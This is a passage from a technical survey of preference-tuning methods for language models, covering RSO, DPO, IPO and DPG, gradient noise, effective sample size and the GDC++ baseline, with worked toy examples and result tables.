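In the example at β = 1, the acceptance probabilities for A, B, C and D are 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Multiplying them by the SFT probabilities and dividing by the total of 0.2625 gives exactly p*. A pair drawn from this distribution includes D about 34% of the time. RSO uses the best candidate to estimate the upper bound that rejection sampling requires, so its result is approximate, particularly when the 64 candidates don't include the best kind of response.

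Liu and colleagues also showed that DPO amounts to logistic regression on preference pairs and that SLiC is nearly a support vector machine, a classifier that uses the hinge loss. They added a version of the hinge loss that, like DPO, measures log-probabilities relative to the SFT model, and tried each of the three losses with pairs from three sources. The figures are a 770-million-parameter policy's win rates against the reference text, as judged by the language model PaLM 2-L.

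| Task | Loss | Given human-labelled pairs | SFT samples, model-labelled | RSO pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | DPO | 67.7% | 69.0% | 71.9% |
| | SLiC hinge | 60.5% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| | Hinge relative to SFT | 66.6% | 68.5% | 70.8% |
| Helpful dialogue | DPO | 24.0% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| | SLiC hinge | 15.7% | 30.7% | 32.6% |
| | Hinge relative to SFT | 22.9% | 36.0% | 38.6% |

On the dialogue task, the source of the pairs mattered more than the loss. Most of the gain came from replacing the given pairs with samples from the SFT model, and rejection sampling added only one to three points. Human raters' preferences on the Reddit summaries did not follow this pattern. With the DPO loss, they chose the RSO model's summary 48% of the time, compared with 21% for the model trained on the given pairs and only 10% for the model trained on SFT samples. Automatic evaluation may therefore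 overstate the benefit of sampling from the SFT model.

The statistical argument for RSO also fits the method's best settings poorly. Liu and colleagues sampled with β = 0.5 but used 0.05 in the loss. Under Bradley-Terry labels, the optimum of a DPO loss with β = 0.05 is proportional to p0 exp(r/0.05), a far sharper distribution than the one they sampled the pairs from.

Later work uses the name DPO-sft for DPO trained on SFT samples labelled by a reward model. Pandey and colleagues use it as their main contrastive comparison, drawing 32 responses per prompt and arranging them in 16 pairs, and derive it as a special case of BRAIn. DPO-sft lacks one advantage of DPO because it needs a reward model, but the developer can still draw all the samples before training begins.

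### Preferences that look certain

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a preference of 100% only if the difference in reward is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy then gives the rejected response zero probability at any β, the weight on the KL penalty. The penalty therefore has no effect on such a pair.

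Small samples can make preferences look certain when they are not. If each labeller has an 80% chance of preferring a response, three labellers will all choose it 51% of the time, and with only one labeller there can be no disagreement. With one label in favour of D, the DPO loss keeps falling as D becomes more likely relative to A. The gradient weight shrinks to about 0.001 when D is a hundred times as likely as A, but never reaches zero. Stopping training early limits this overfitting. Training a separate reward model also helps somewhat, because in practice it underfits such data and gives finite rewards.

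Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), the alternative that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, maximises the probability that labellers prefer the policy's responses, with a KL penalty. DPO in effect maximises the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper limit. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* gives the resulting loss for one pair, here with β for the temperature:

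(log(π(yw|x)/p0(yw|x)) − log(π(yl|x)/p0(yl|x)) − 1/(2β))².

The policy's target gap is now finite. At β = 1 it is 0.5, so a single label in favour of D raises the ratio of D to A from 0.10 to 0.165 and no further. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) warns that a policy with zero IPO loss can therefore still give the rejected response a higher probability. In the example, D becomes more probable than A only if β is below about 0.22. Whether that is a fault depends on the aim, since A is also more probable than D in the target distribution at β = 1.

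Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated IPO's advantage on small choice problems, not on language models. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO, like DPO, limits how far the ratio of two probabilities can move but does not keep either probability close to its original value.

### When both probabilities move together

In practice, the preferred and rejected responses often become less likely at the same time, with the rejected one falling further. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace this to what they call gradient entanglement. Write gw and gl for the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. After one small DPO step,

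change in log π(yw|x) ≈ C (‖gw‖² − gw·gl),
change in log π(yl|x) ≈ C (gw·gl − ‖gl‖²),

where C is a positive number that combines the learning rate with the DPO weight. The gap between the two changes by C‖gw − gl‖², which is never negative. But if the two scores point in similar directions, gw·gl can exceed ‖gw‖², and the preferred response then loses probability. If gw·gl exceeds ‖gl‖² instead, the rejected response gains probability.

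The toy policy does not have this problem at the start of training. For D and A, gw·gl is −0.185, so D rises and A falls. Real responses, however, are sequences of tokens that share the same network parameters, and similar responses have similar scores.

Yuan and colleagues tested this by training a small GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short messages. When the two responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred one became more likely. When both continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the preferred response became less likely, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. Their explanation is that the update raises the probability of the shared words after the right label and lowers it after the wrong one. If the model is already more confident of these words after the right label, the downward push is stronger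 than the upward one. Because the parameters are largely shared, the words then become less likely after both labels.

SLiC's λ term is one way to keep the preferred response from becoming less likely. If the preferred response serves as the reference, its weight becomes 1 + λ, while the rejected response keeps a weight of −1. The preferred response's probability can then rise as long as gw·gl is less than (1 + λ)‖gw‖². The larger weight also makes it harder to lower the rejected response's probability. In tests on Reddit summaries with Mistral 7B, preferred responses became more likely under losses with such a term, including SLiC's, whereas under DPO both responses tended to become less likely.

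A fall in the preferred response's probability is not always an error, however. If a labeller prefers B to A in the example, the target distribution lowers A from 0.50 to 0.238, but it also lowers B from 0.30 to 0.286 because C and D gain probability. The fall matters most when the developer wants the model to reproduce the preferred response, such as a correct proof or a human demonstration, while a rise in the rejected response's probability is most serious when that response is unsafe. The benefit of the remedy is less clear on ordinary preference data. Liu and colleagues left SLiC's λ term out of their experiments because it had not improved results significantly.

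### Pairs that no longer resemble the policy

Most contrastive training uses pairs collected before it starts. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that such data may leave much of the policy undetermined. If the dataset compares only responses A and D, any policy in which D is 0.8 times as likely as A minimises the DPO loss. Such a policy can give A and D a combined probability of 1.8% and divide the remaining 98.2% between the other responses, B and C, in any proportion.

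They also prove that a gradient step raises a response's probability if its true win rate exceeds the rate the policy implies, and leaves the probabilities of responses outside the data unchanged. The second result is only approximate when probabilities must sum to one. In the example, one DPO step with a learning rate of 1 leaves the logits of B and C unchanged but lowers A's probability from 0.50 to 0.363. D gains 0.049 of the probability A loses, and B and C together gain the other 0.088, although neither is in the pair.

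DPO has no explicit KL penalty during training to correct such drift. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) expand the DPO loss around the starting point and find a squared term that acts like a KL penalty. The two gradients match if the pairs come from the current policy. If the pairs come from the SFT model, the match gets worse as the policy moves away from that model, and the squared term can even push probability towards responses outside the data. In a problem with four possible actions, the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction at high β but could point in opposing directions at low β.

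Nguyen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the loss on each pair by π/p0 for both responses. This reintroduces importance weights, which the method had avoided. If the policy in the running example had reached the target, the pair A, B would have a weight of 0.45 and the pair C, D a weight of 7.26. The range would be far wider for long texts, so they cap the weights, which reduces variance but adds some bias. They report less over-optimisation, meaning less loss of quality as training continues, especially at low β.

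Chi-squared preference optimisation changes DPO's penalty but keeps the original preference pairs. In an example constructed in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), it leaves more probability than DPO does on both the best response and a safe baseline response.

Online DPO draws new pairs from the current policy and labels them during training. The regularising term then works as intended, and the policy gets feedback on the responses it currently produces. However, this requires repeated sampling and a reward model or other automatic judge, so the method loses much of what makes DPO simpler than reinforcement learning.

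### Contrastive methods in current use

Contrastive training on fixed datasets remains common in openly documented models. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert recommends it as the starting point for most practitioners because it is simple and performs well compared with reinforcement learning on preferences. He reports that the choice of contrastive algorithm matters far less than the initial model and the data. Online methods may reach higher peak performance, and he gives the displacement of probabilities as the main proposed reason, followed by stale training responses.

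Practitioners have not settled how closely the pairs must match the policy. Work related to Tülu 3, released in November 2024, indicated that some responses should come from the model being trained. In 2025, the Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 teams independently instead used preferred responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a much smaller model in the same family. The idea, known as delta learning, is that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them.

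## Why the distribution-matching gradient is noisy

DPG's weights have no upper limit, unlike DPO's, and large weights add noise to its gradient. But the gradient is noisy even when all the weights are equal.

### The variance of one sample

Let G = (P(y)/q(y)) ∇log π(y) be the contribution of one response sampled from the proposal q. Korbak and colleagues measure its noise as the expected squared distance from its mean:

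Var(G) = E_q[‖G‖²] − ‖E_q[G]‖².

The first term is the second moment. Writing out the average gives

E_q[‖G‖²] = Σ_y (P(y)²/q(y)) ‖∇log π(y)‖².

The proposal's probability is in the denominator, so responses that are common under the target but rare under the proposal contribute most. Averaging over m independent samples divides the variance by m.

In the running example, the SFT model is both the proposal and the initial policy. The score of response y then has squared length 1 − 2π(y) + Σπ², where the sum runs over all four responses.

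| Response | Chance | Weight | Squared length of score | Contribution to second moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.365 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.765 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.15 | 4 | 1.065 | 2.56 |
| D | 0.05 | 8 | 1.265 | 4.05 |
| Sum | | | | 7.70 |

Subtracting the squared length of the expected update, 0.47, from the second moment leaves a variance of 7.23. D accounts for 53% of the second moment even though it appears in only one draw out of twenty. A appears in half of all draws and accounts for 2%.

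The variance of 7.23 means little by itself, because multiplying P by ten would multiply it by a hundred, and a smaller learning rate would undo the change. The noise ratio, defined here as the variance divided by the squared length of the expected update, is more useful. It is 15.3 here, so a batch needs about 15 responses to reduce the noise to the size of the expected update.

Part of the noise comes from the exponential in P/q = exp(r/β). An ordinary policy gradient uses the reward itself, which gives the four responses weights of 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 at the start of training. Its variance is 0.60 and its noise ratio is 6.4, less than half of DPG's. A wider range of rewards would increase the difference, since at β = 1 a reward gap of 5 makes one weight 148 times the other.

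However, the comparison depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 3 to every reward leaves the target unchanged but raises the policy gradient's noise ratio from 6.4 to 101. DPG's ratio stays at 15.3, because the addition multiplies all its weights by the same factor. The policy gradient is reliably less noisy than DPG only with a baseline, which removes the effect of the added constant.

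Rarity increases the noise more. Suppose the SFT model produced D once in a thousand draws instead of once in twenty, and D's weight were 400 instead of 8. D's probability under P would still be 0.40, so the target would hardly change, but DPG's noise ratio would rise from 15 to 359.

### Sharper targets and the effective sample size

The effective sample size measures how much of a batch is left after weighting. For weights w1, …, wn it is

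(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

which equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single response has all the weight. In large batches, the effective fraction of the samples approaches (E_q[w])²/E_q[w²]. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, write this limit as exp(−D2(p*||q)), where D2 is the Rényi divergence of order 2, a relative of the KL divergence that is more sensitive to large ratios.

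The weights become less even as β falls. The table keeps the SFT model as the proposal and divides G by Z, so the rows are on the same scale.

| β | Weights of A, B, C, D | Effective fraction | Variance | Squared length of expected update | Noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0.60 | 1.64 | 0.11 | 15.3 |
| 0.5 | 1, 4, 16, 64 | 0.21 | 5.31 | 0.39 | 13.7 |
| 0.25 | 1, 16, 256, 4,096 | 0.07 | 16.4 | 0.93 | 17.7 |

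The variance grows tenfold as β falls from 1 to 0.25. The noise ratio hardly changes, because the SFT model is also further from the sharper target, which makes the expected update larger. But at low β, nearly all of the expected update comes from rare, very large steps. D makes up 82% of the target at β = 0.25, yet 44% of batches of 16 contain no D.

The effective sample size predicts the noise fairly well here. Sampling from the target would give a per-sample variance of 0.74 at β = 1. Dividing by the effective fraction gives 1.23, close to the true large-batch figure of 1.28 for self-normalised weights. The formula is only approximate because, as Owen points out, it treats the weights as fixed, although they depend on the same draws as the quantities being averaged.

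More seriously, a batch carries no information about the responses missing from it. Four copies of A have equal weights, so their effective sample size is a perfect 4, but we learn nothing about B, C or D from them. A high measured effective sample size is therefore only weak evidence that the gradient is accurate, though a low one is still a clear warning.

### Long responses

A language model's probability for a response is a product of token probabilities, so the ratio between two models' probabilities is a product as well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the logarithm of such a product is approximately normal under mild conditions. If log w has mean m and variance s², then E[w] = exp(m + s²/2) and E[w²] = exp(2m + 2s²), and the effective fraction is

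exp(2m + s²) / exp(2m + 2s²) = exp(−s²).

If tokens are independent, their variances add. A standard deviation of 0.1 per token means that each token's probability typically differs by about 10%. Over 500 tokens, this gives s² = 5 and an effective fraction of 0.7%, which is less than one response in a batch of 128.

An exact calculation gives nearly the same answer without assuming normality. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gives a formula that covers a series of choices between two options, where the proposal takes one option with probability ρ and the target takes it with probability 1 − ρ. After T choices, the variance of the weight is A^T − 1, with

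A = (ρ³ + (1 − ρ)³) / (ρ(1 − ρ)).

At ρ = 0.525, each choice moves the log-weight up or down by 0.1. After 500 choices the variance of the weight is about 146, which reduces the effective sample size to 0.68% of the samples drawn. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* also proves that self-normalising the weights does not remove the exponential growth.

Sample estimates can also fail to show this growth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives an example in which the variance rises from 2.8 over four steps to 5.8 billion over 64. An estimate from 100,000 simulated runs put the variance lower at 64 steps than at 32, because the runs that account for most of the 64-step variance were too rare to appear in the sample.

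Variance may overstate how many samples are needed because it is very sensitive to extremely rare weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that in a fairly general setting the required number is about exp(KL(p*||q)). For normal log-weights the divergence is s²/2, so the 500-token example needs on the order of 12 samples by this rule, while the variance rule requires 148 for a single effective sample. The lower figure is only a rough guide because, according to Owen, the theorem guarantees 95% confidence only with 6.55 trillion times as many samples.

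Either way, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which studies how to assess one model using another's responses, concludes that a divergence of 0.03 per token leaves negligible coverage of the target for typical responses of 100 to 500 tokens. At that divergence, Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule would require about 20 samples for 100 tokens and 3.3 million for 500.

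At the start of preference tuning, however, length need not matter. If the SFT model p0 is the proposal, its token probabilities cancel and the weight is exp(r/β), where r is a single reward for the whole response. Once the proposal q has moved away from p0, the weight becomes exp(r/β) p0/q, and p0/q is a product over tokens. The two factors offset each other if q has moved towards the target. Length adds noise when q changes in ways that do not raise the reward, such as slightly different wording on every line.

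The method in *Sharpen Without Search* lacks this protection because its target raises a model's own probability for each answer to the fourth power, which makes the equivalent of the reward a sum over tokens too. When the model being trained served as its own proposal, random variation in the sampled tokens gave the log-weight a standard deviation of 4.6 per token. Over 64 tokens, the standard deviation grows to 37, or a factor of about 10^16 in the weight, and one of 16 candidate answers received all the weight. Sampling from the same model at a lower temperature raised the effective fraction to between 0.39 and 0.64, so the choice of proposal can matter more than the length.

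In a small example of the same kind, Owen estimates how often a ten-task software project would take more than 70 days. Owen first made every task four times longer on average, which gave an effective sample size of 4.9 out of 10,000 draws, with one draw having 43% of the weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that usually determine the finishing date gave an effective sample size of 7,470 out of 200,000. However, *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) constructs small problems in which dropping factors from the product does not reduce the variance.

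Sequence-level weights also cause problems in reinforcement learning. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, using responses from copies of the policy up to ten updates old and capping each weight at 8. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed. The policy then moved sharply away from the one that had generated the responses, and accuracy fell. This order fits their view that noisy updates cause training to collapse, but a policy already drifting for another reason would also reduce the effective sample size.

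Even fresh responses do not have weights of exactly one. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers usually generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another. Even with identical model parameters, the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token because they differ in numerical precision and order of calculation.

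### Noise that remains at the optimum

Suppose the policy has reached the target and DPG samples from the policy itself. Then P(y)/π(y) = Z for every response, and G = Z ∇log π(y). The expected score is zero, so

E_π[G] = 0 and Var(G) = Z² E_π[‖∇log π(y)‖²].

The variance is positive unless every response has a score of zero, in which case the policy could not learn anything. In the example, the variance is 4.41 × 0.744 = 3.28, almost half its initial value. If the SFT model is still the proposal, it is 5.66.

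The noise ratio therefore grows without limit as the policy approaches the target. With the current policy as the proposal, the ratio is 15 at the SFT model, 33 halfway to the target and 116 three-quarters of the way there. At a fixed learning rate and batch size, the policy keeps moving around the target instead of settling. Subtracting a baseline can remove this noise, but drawing better samples cannot.

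*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves a corresponding result for a student model that learns from a teacher. It compares supervised training on responses sampled from the teacher, which minimises the forward KL, with on-policy distillation, which minimises the reverse KL. In on-policy distillation, the student samples the responses, and each response's score, ∇log π, is weighted by log(teacher's probability/student's probability). When the two models are identical, both expected gradients are zero, but the supervised gradient still varies between batches. Its covariance with m responses is F/m, where F = E_π[∇log π ∇log πᵀ] is the Fisher information. The distillation gradient is zero in every batch because every weight is log 1 = 0.

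That advantage requires a normalised target. A teacher model supplies exact probabilities, but a reward supplies only the unnormalised P. At the optimum, the policy gradient on J weights every response by β log Z, which is 0.742 in the example, so its variance is still 0.41. With a reward-defined target, the reverse KL gradient is noise-free at the optimum only if something cancels the unknown log Z.

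The ordering can reverse when the two models differ greatly. If the student often gives responses to which the teacher assigns a tiny probability ε, the variance of the distillation gradient grows like (log ε)², while the variance of the supervised gradient stays bounded. This does not help DPG, because DPG lacks the target samples that supervised training uses and has to approximate them with importance weights, which are least reliable when the models differ this much.

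Huang, Yan and colleagues also ran both methods on small models. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Teacher | Student before | Teacher's score | Supervised | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | same model after 50 steps of reinforcement learning | 8.10 | 12.95 | 16.78 | 17.77 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | same model after 200 steps | 8.10 | 23.76 | 26.07 | 26.63 |
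| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL, a stronger reasoning model | 53.56 | 72.27 | 72.94 | 72.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | JustRL | 15.27 | 72.27 | 47.46 | 3.18 |

Only the last row shows a large difference, and it agrees with the theory. The other differences are about a point or less and come from single runs. With the nearby teachers, both students also outscored the teacher they were supposed to match, so these scores are a poor measure of how well either method reached its target. Noise could explain the failure in the last row, but so could unreliable guidance from the teacher on text it would never have written.

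Noise can also have a lasting effect when the target changes with the policy. Huang, Yan and colleagues study this in iterative self-distillation, where a model repeatedly samples responses and trains on them with equal weights. The expected update is zero, but they prove that the expected entropy, a measure of how varied the responses are, falls at each step. They assume plain gradient descent and that entropy is concave in the parameters along every possible update step.

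Concavity is a strong assumption. For a policy with two responses and one logit, it holds only while neither response has a probability above about 82%. Above that, small random steps raise the expected entropy. In their experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, entropy nevertheless declined over long runs. It also declined when they reversed the sign of every update, which makes common responses less likely. Most steps then raised the entropy, but the occasional falls were large enough to outweigh them.

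Accumulated noise is one proposed cause of the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning. The implied target there is the policy's own distribution over correct answers, which changes during training. DPG's target is fixed, so if noise pushes the policy away from it, the expected gradient points back toward it.

### The noise in contrastive losses

Contrastive losses have noise from the labels and from the choice of pairs. Suppose we draw two responses for DPO from the SFT model in the running example, and a labeller chooses between them according to the Bradley-Terry formula. At β = 1, the first update from one pair has a variance of 0.30, of which 0.25 comes from the randomness of the label and 0.05 from the choice of pair.

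The total is much smaller than DPG's 7.23, but the expected update is also much smaller, with a squared length of 0.018. DPO's noise ratio is 16.6 per pair, slightly higher than DPG's 15.3 per response, and each pair requires two responses. In this small example, contrastive gradients are no less noisy relative to their signal. This is a reason not to treat bounded weights as evidence that a gradient is accurate.

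DPO's noise advantage appears when good responses are very rare. If D has a probability of one in a thousand and a weight of 400, DPG's noise ratio rises to 359, while DPO's stays at 16.6 because DPO learns almost nothing about D. DPO's expected push on D's logit drops from 0.031 to 0.001, while DPG's rises from 0.295 to 0.398. Pandey and colleagues are right that distribution matching has noisy gradients, but some of the difference arises because it learns from responses that DPO barely uses.

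DPO's label noise also persists at the optimum. The weight on a pair is β times the difference between the label, which is 1 or 0, and the policy's implied probability that the label is 1. If the true probability is P, the variance of that weight is β²P(1 − P) throughout training, which is at most β²/4. For D and A at β = 1, the variance is 0.099 both at the start and when DPO has reached the right ratio.

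Labelling mistakes are more serious because they change the optimum. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) discusses a standard model in which each recorded preference has a small chance of being reversed, and notes that ordinary DPO is not robust to these errors. If one label in ten is reversed, the share of labels favouring D over A falls from 89% to 81%. DPO then makes D 0.43 times as likely as A instead of 0.8 times, and more data with the same error rate will not correct this.

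The choice of prompts affects gradient noise, as does the choice of responses. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) splits the variance of the DPO gradient into a part from the weights and a part from the directions of the updates. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the size of the gradient varied about three times as much for complex prompts as for simple ones. The paper calls a prompt complex if its sampled responses differ widely in how predictable they are to another language model. Measuring only the size of the gradient leaves out most label noise, because reversing a label at the start of training reverses the direction of the update without changing its size.

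*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that a prompt can produce only small DPO gradients, and so gives little training signal, if the preferences between its responses vary little. In the paper's experiments with UltraFeedback's original human annotations, training on the 10% of prompts with the most variable preferences gave better results than training on the whole dataset.

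## Subtracting the partition function as a baseline

A policy that has reached its target still receives noisy updates from DPG, because every response it samples has the same positive weight, the partition function Z. In 2022, Korbak and colleagues removed this noise by subtracting Z from the weights. They borrowed the idea from reinforcement learning, where baselines date back to the 1980s.

### Baselines in REINFORCE

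REINFORCE estimates the gradient of the expected reward by averaging R(y) ∇log π(y) over sampled responses. Suppose a policy with a single logit chooses between two equally likely responses, with rewards of 101 and 99. The score ∇log π(y) is +0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse one, so a single sample gives an estimate of either +50.5 or −49.5. These average to the true gradient, +0.5, but each is off by 50. If we subtract 100 from both rewards, the estimate is +0.5 whichever response is sampled.

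A baseline b works this way in general:

∇E_π[R] = E_π[(R(y) − b) ∇log π(y)].

Subtracting b does not change the average gradient estimate because the expected score is zero. The baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled response. *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, 2001) treats baselines as control variates, which are terms with a known average that reduce noise when they are correlated with the estimate.

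The usual choice for b is the average reward. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace this choice to Richard Sutton, who proposed it in 1984 without an analytical reason.

### From the average reward to Z

In DPG, P/π stands where the reward would be. It changes with the policy's parameters, but Korbak and colleagues point out that estimating the gradient at any fixed setting of the parameters is the same problem as in reinforcement learning. The baseline therefore carries over, and the average of P/π has a simple form:

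E_π[P(y)/π(y)] = Σ P(y) = Z.

The on-policy update becomes E_π[(P/π − Z) ∇log π]. An average-reward baseline changes as the policy improves, so a developer has to keep re-estimating it. Z does not depend on the parameters, so GDC++ can average its estimates over all of training. These estimates also become less noisy as the proposal q approaches the target. In the running example, a single sample of P/q has a standard deviation of 1.70 when the SFT model is the proposal, 0.69 when the proposal is halfway to the target, and zero at the target.

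Off policy, the expected score is no longer zero, because the samples come from q. The ratio π/q corrects for this, since E_q[(π/q) ∇log π] = 0. The GDC++ update for a response drawn from q, with learning rate η, is

θ ← θ + η [P(y)/q(y) − Z π(y)/q(y)] ∇log π(y).

The bracket, called the advantage, equals Z(p* − π)/q. It is positive for responses that the policy produces too rarely and negative for ones it produces too often. The rest of the algorithm is the same as in GDC, including the rule that replaces the proposal when the policy gets closer to the target.

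### The effect in the example

With the SFT model as both proposal and policy, the baseline is 2.1 for every response.

| Response | Chance | DPG weight | GDC++ weight | Second moment, DPG | Second moment, GDC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | −1.1 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | −0.1 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.15 | 4 | +1.9 | 2.56 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.05 | 8 | +5.9 | 4.05 | 2.20 |
| Sum | | | | 7.70 | 3.00 |

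Subtracting the baseline leaves the expected update unchanged and reduces the variance from 7.23 to 2.53. A batch that contains only A now lowers A's probability, as it should.

The benefit grows during training. The table gives the noise ratio with the current policy as the proposal.

| Policy | Without baseline | With baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 15.3 | 5.4 |
| Halfway to the target | 33 | 2.2 |
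| Three-quarters of the way | 116 | 2.0 |

When the policy π equals the target p*, the variance is 3.28 without the baseline and zero with it. With the baseline, the variance is zero even if the SFT model is still the proposal, because p* − π is zero for every response.

### The GPT-2 experiments

Korbak and colleagues compared GDC with GDC++ on ten tasks, using the same small GPT-2 as the earlier GDC work. Six tasks had pointwise constraints, two had distributional constraints, and two combined both. These are the final results for the pointwise tasks.

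| Constraint | KL(p*\|\|π), GDC | KL(p*\|\|π), GDC++ | Satisfied, GDC | Satisfied, GDC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word "amazing" | 2.57 | 2.10 | 65% | 69% |
| Word "WikiLeaks" | 3.22 | 2.21 | 75% | 77% |
| Science words | 2.27 | 1.78 | 52% | 54% |
| Political words | 2.70 | 2.01 | 58% | 49% |
| Positive sentiment | 1.68 | 1.67 | 59% | 60% |
| Negative sentiment | 1.72 | 1.66 | 52% | 51% |

The baseline did more to bring the policy closer to the target than to increase how often it satisfied the constraints. For "amazing", the divergence fell by 0.47. By the identity for pointwise constraints, only 0.06 of that came from the larger share of texts containing the word, and the rest came from better proportions among those texts. For political words, fewer texts satisfied the constraint, yet the policy ended closer to its target.

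On the two distributional tasks, GDC finished further from the target than the untrained model, at 0.74 against 0.39 and 0.53 against 0.40. GDC++ reached 0.33 and 0.30. The paper reports a lower divergence for GDC++ on all ten tasks, but its figures show this on only nine. The exception is a task that combined sports words with a balance of pronouns, where GDC scored 0.24 and GDC++ 0.87. The paper gives no error bars and says the variation between random seeds is negligible. Even so, the differences on the sentiment tasks are too small to be strong evidence.

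Korbak and colleagues tested whether the baseline reduced noise on one pointwise and one distributional task, using three seeds for each. Both the gradient and the advantage had lower variance under GDC++.

They then varied the batch size from 256 to 2,048 texts. GDC++ needed 1 million samples with batches of 256, and 4 million with batches of 2,048, before half of its texts contained "amazing". GDC with batches of 256 never reached half. At one update per batch, however, GDC++ needed about 3,900 updates with the smaller batches, twice as many as with the larger ones.

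Lower variance may not be the only reason for these gains. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that gradient noise and the curvature of the objective do not fully determine how a policy learns from rewards. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that in the natural policy gradient algorithm, a baseline helps by making updates less aggressive. GDC++ both lowers the variance and stops common responses from becoming more likely each time the policy samples them, so the GPT-2 experiments cannot separate the two effects.

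### Rare responses keep their large weights

The baseline helps least when the weights are most uneven, because subtracting a constant does little to reduce a very large weight. On policy, it lowers the second moment of the weights from E[w²] to E[w²] − Z², a reduction of Z²/E[w²], which is the effective fraction of the batch from the previous section. If all scores have about the same length, the baseline removes about the same fraction of the gradient's second moment.

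In the example, the effective fraction is 0.60 and the baseline removes 61% of the gradient's second moment. If D has a probability of one in a thousand and a weight of 400, the effective fraction is 0.03. The baseline then only reduces D's weight from 400 to 398 and the noise ratio from 359 to 350.

Requiring a word is similar. If a share s of the policy's texts contain the word, and those texts have the right relative probabilities, the effective fraction is also s. The baseline is nearly useless when one text in a thousand contains the word, but it removes half of the second moment when half of the texts do.

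The noise persisted in later experiments. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) trained GPT-2 on four single-word constraints, using DPG with this baseline and versions that minimise other divergences. DPG did worst, even on the forward KL that it minimises, and its weights varied widely. Larger batches reduced the variance, but DPG still did worse than the other versions. It also did worse when the target was a model with the same architecture as the policy, so an unreachable target cannot fully explain the results.

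### Z is not the best constant

The average reward does not generally minimise the variance. The best constant gives more influence to responses with long scores:

b* = E_π[‖∇log π‖² w] / E_π[‖∇log π‖²],

where w is the reward, or P/π in DPG. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), which concerns training language models as agents, gives the exact cost of using another constant b: the variance rises by E_π[‖∇log π‖²] (b − b*)².

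In the example, b* is 2.81 and gives a variance of 2.21, compared with 2.53 for Z, so Z achieves 94% of the largest variance reduction possible with a constant. When response D is rare, even the best constant would lower the noise ratio only from 350 to 349.

The difference matters more when there are very few possible responses. For two responses, Peter Dayan showed in 1990 that the best baseline weights each reward by the probability of the other response. If the policy gives 90% to a response with reward 1 and 10% to one with reward 0, the average reward is 0.9 but the best baseline is 0.1. With that baseline, both samples produce the same update, so the gradient estimate has no variance. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the general formula for language models, but practitioners have rarely used it. It requires the squared length of each response's gradient, whereas ordinary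 training computes only the gradient of the whole batch.

### When the policy drifts from the proposal

Off policy, the baseline contains the ratio π/q, which can be noisier than P/q, the weight the baseline is meant to stabilize. When the proposal q is the SFT model, P/q does not depend on the length of the response, but π/q is a product over all its tokens.

If the policy's wording has drifted in ways unrelated to the reward, the baseline changes the second moment of the weights by

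Z² (E_q[(π/q)²] − 2).

This is negative only while E_q[(π/q)²] is below 2, or equivalently while the effective fraction for π/q is above one half. If the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, E_q[(π/q)²] reaches 2 at about 70 tokens. At 500 tokens, the baseline would raise the second moment in the example from 7.3 to about 650. Multiplying the baseline by a factor smaller than Z would limit this increase without adding bias, but would also remove less noise.

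The GPT-2 experiments were only a mild test of this problem, because they used texts of just 40 tokens and replaced the proposal as the policy improved. In preference tuning, where responses are longer, Pandey and colleagues found that using a baseline without self-normalisation brought almost no improvement.

### A separate Z for every prompt

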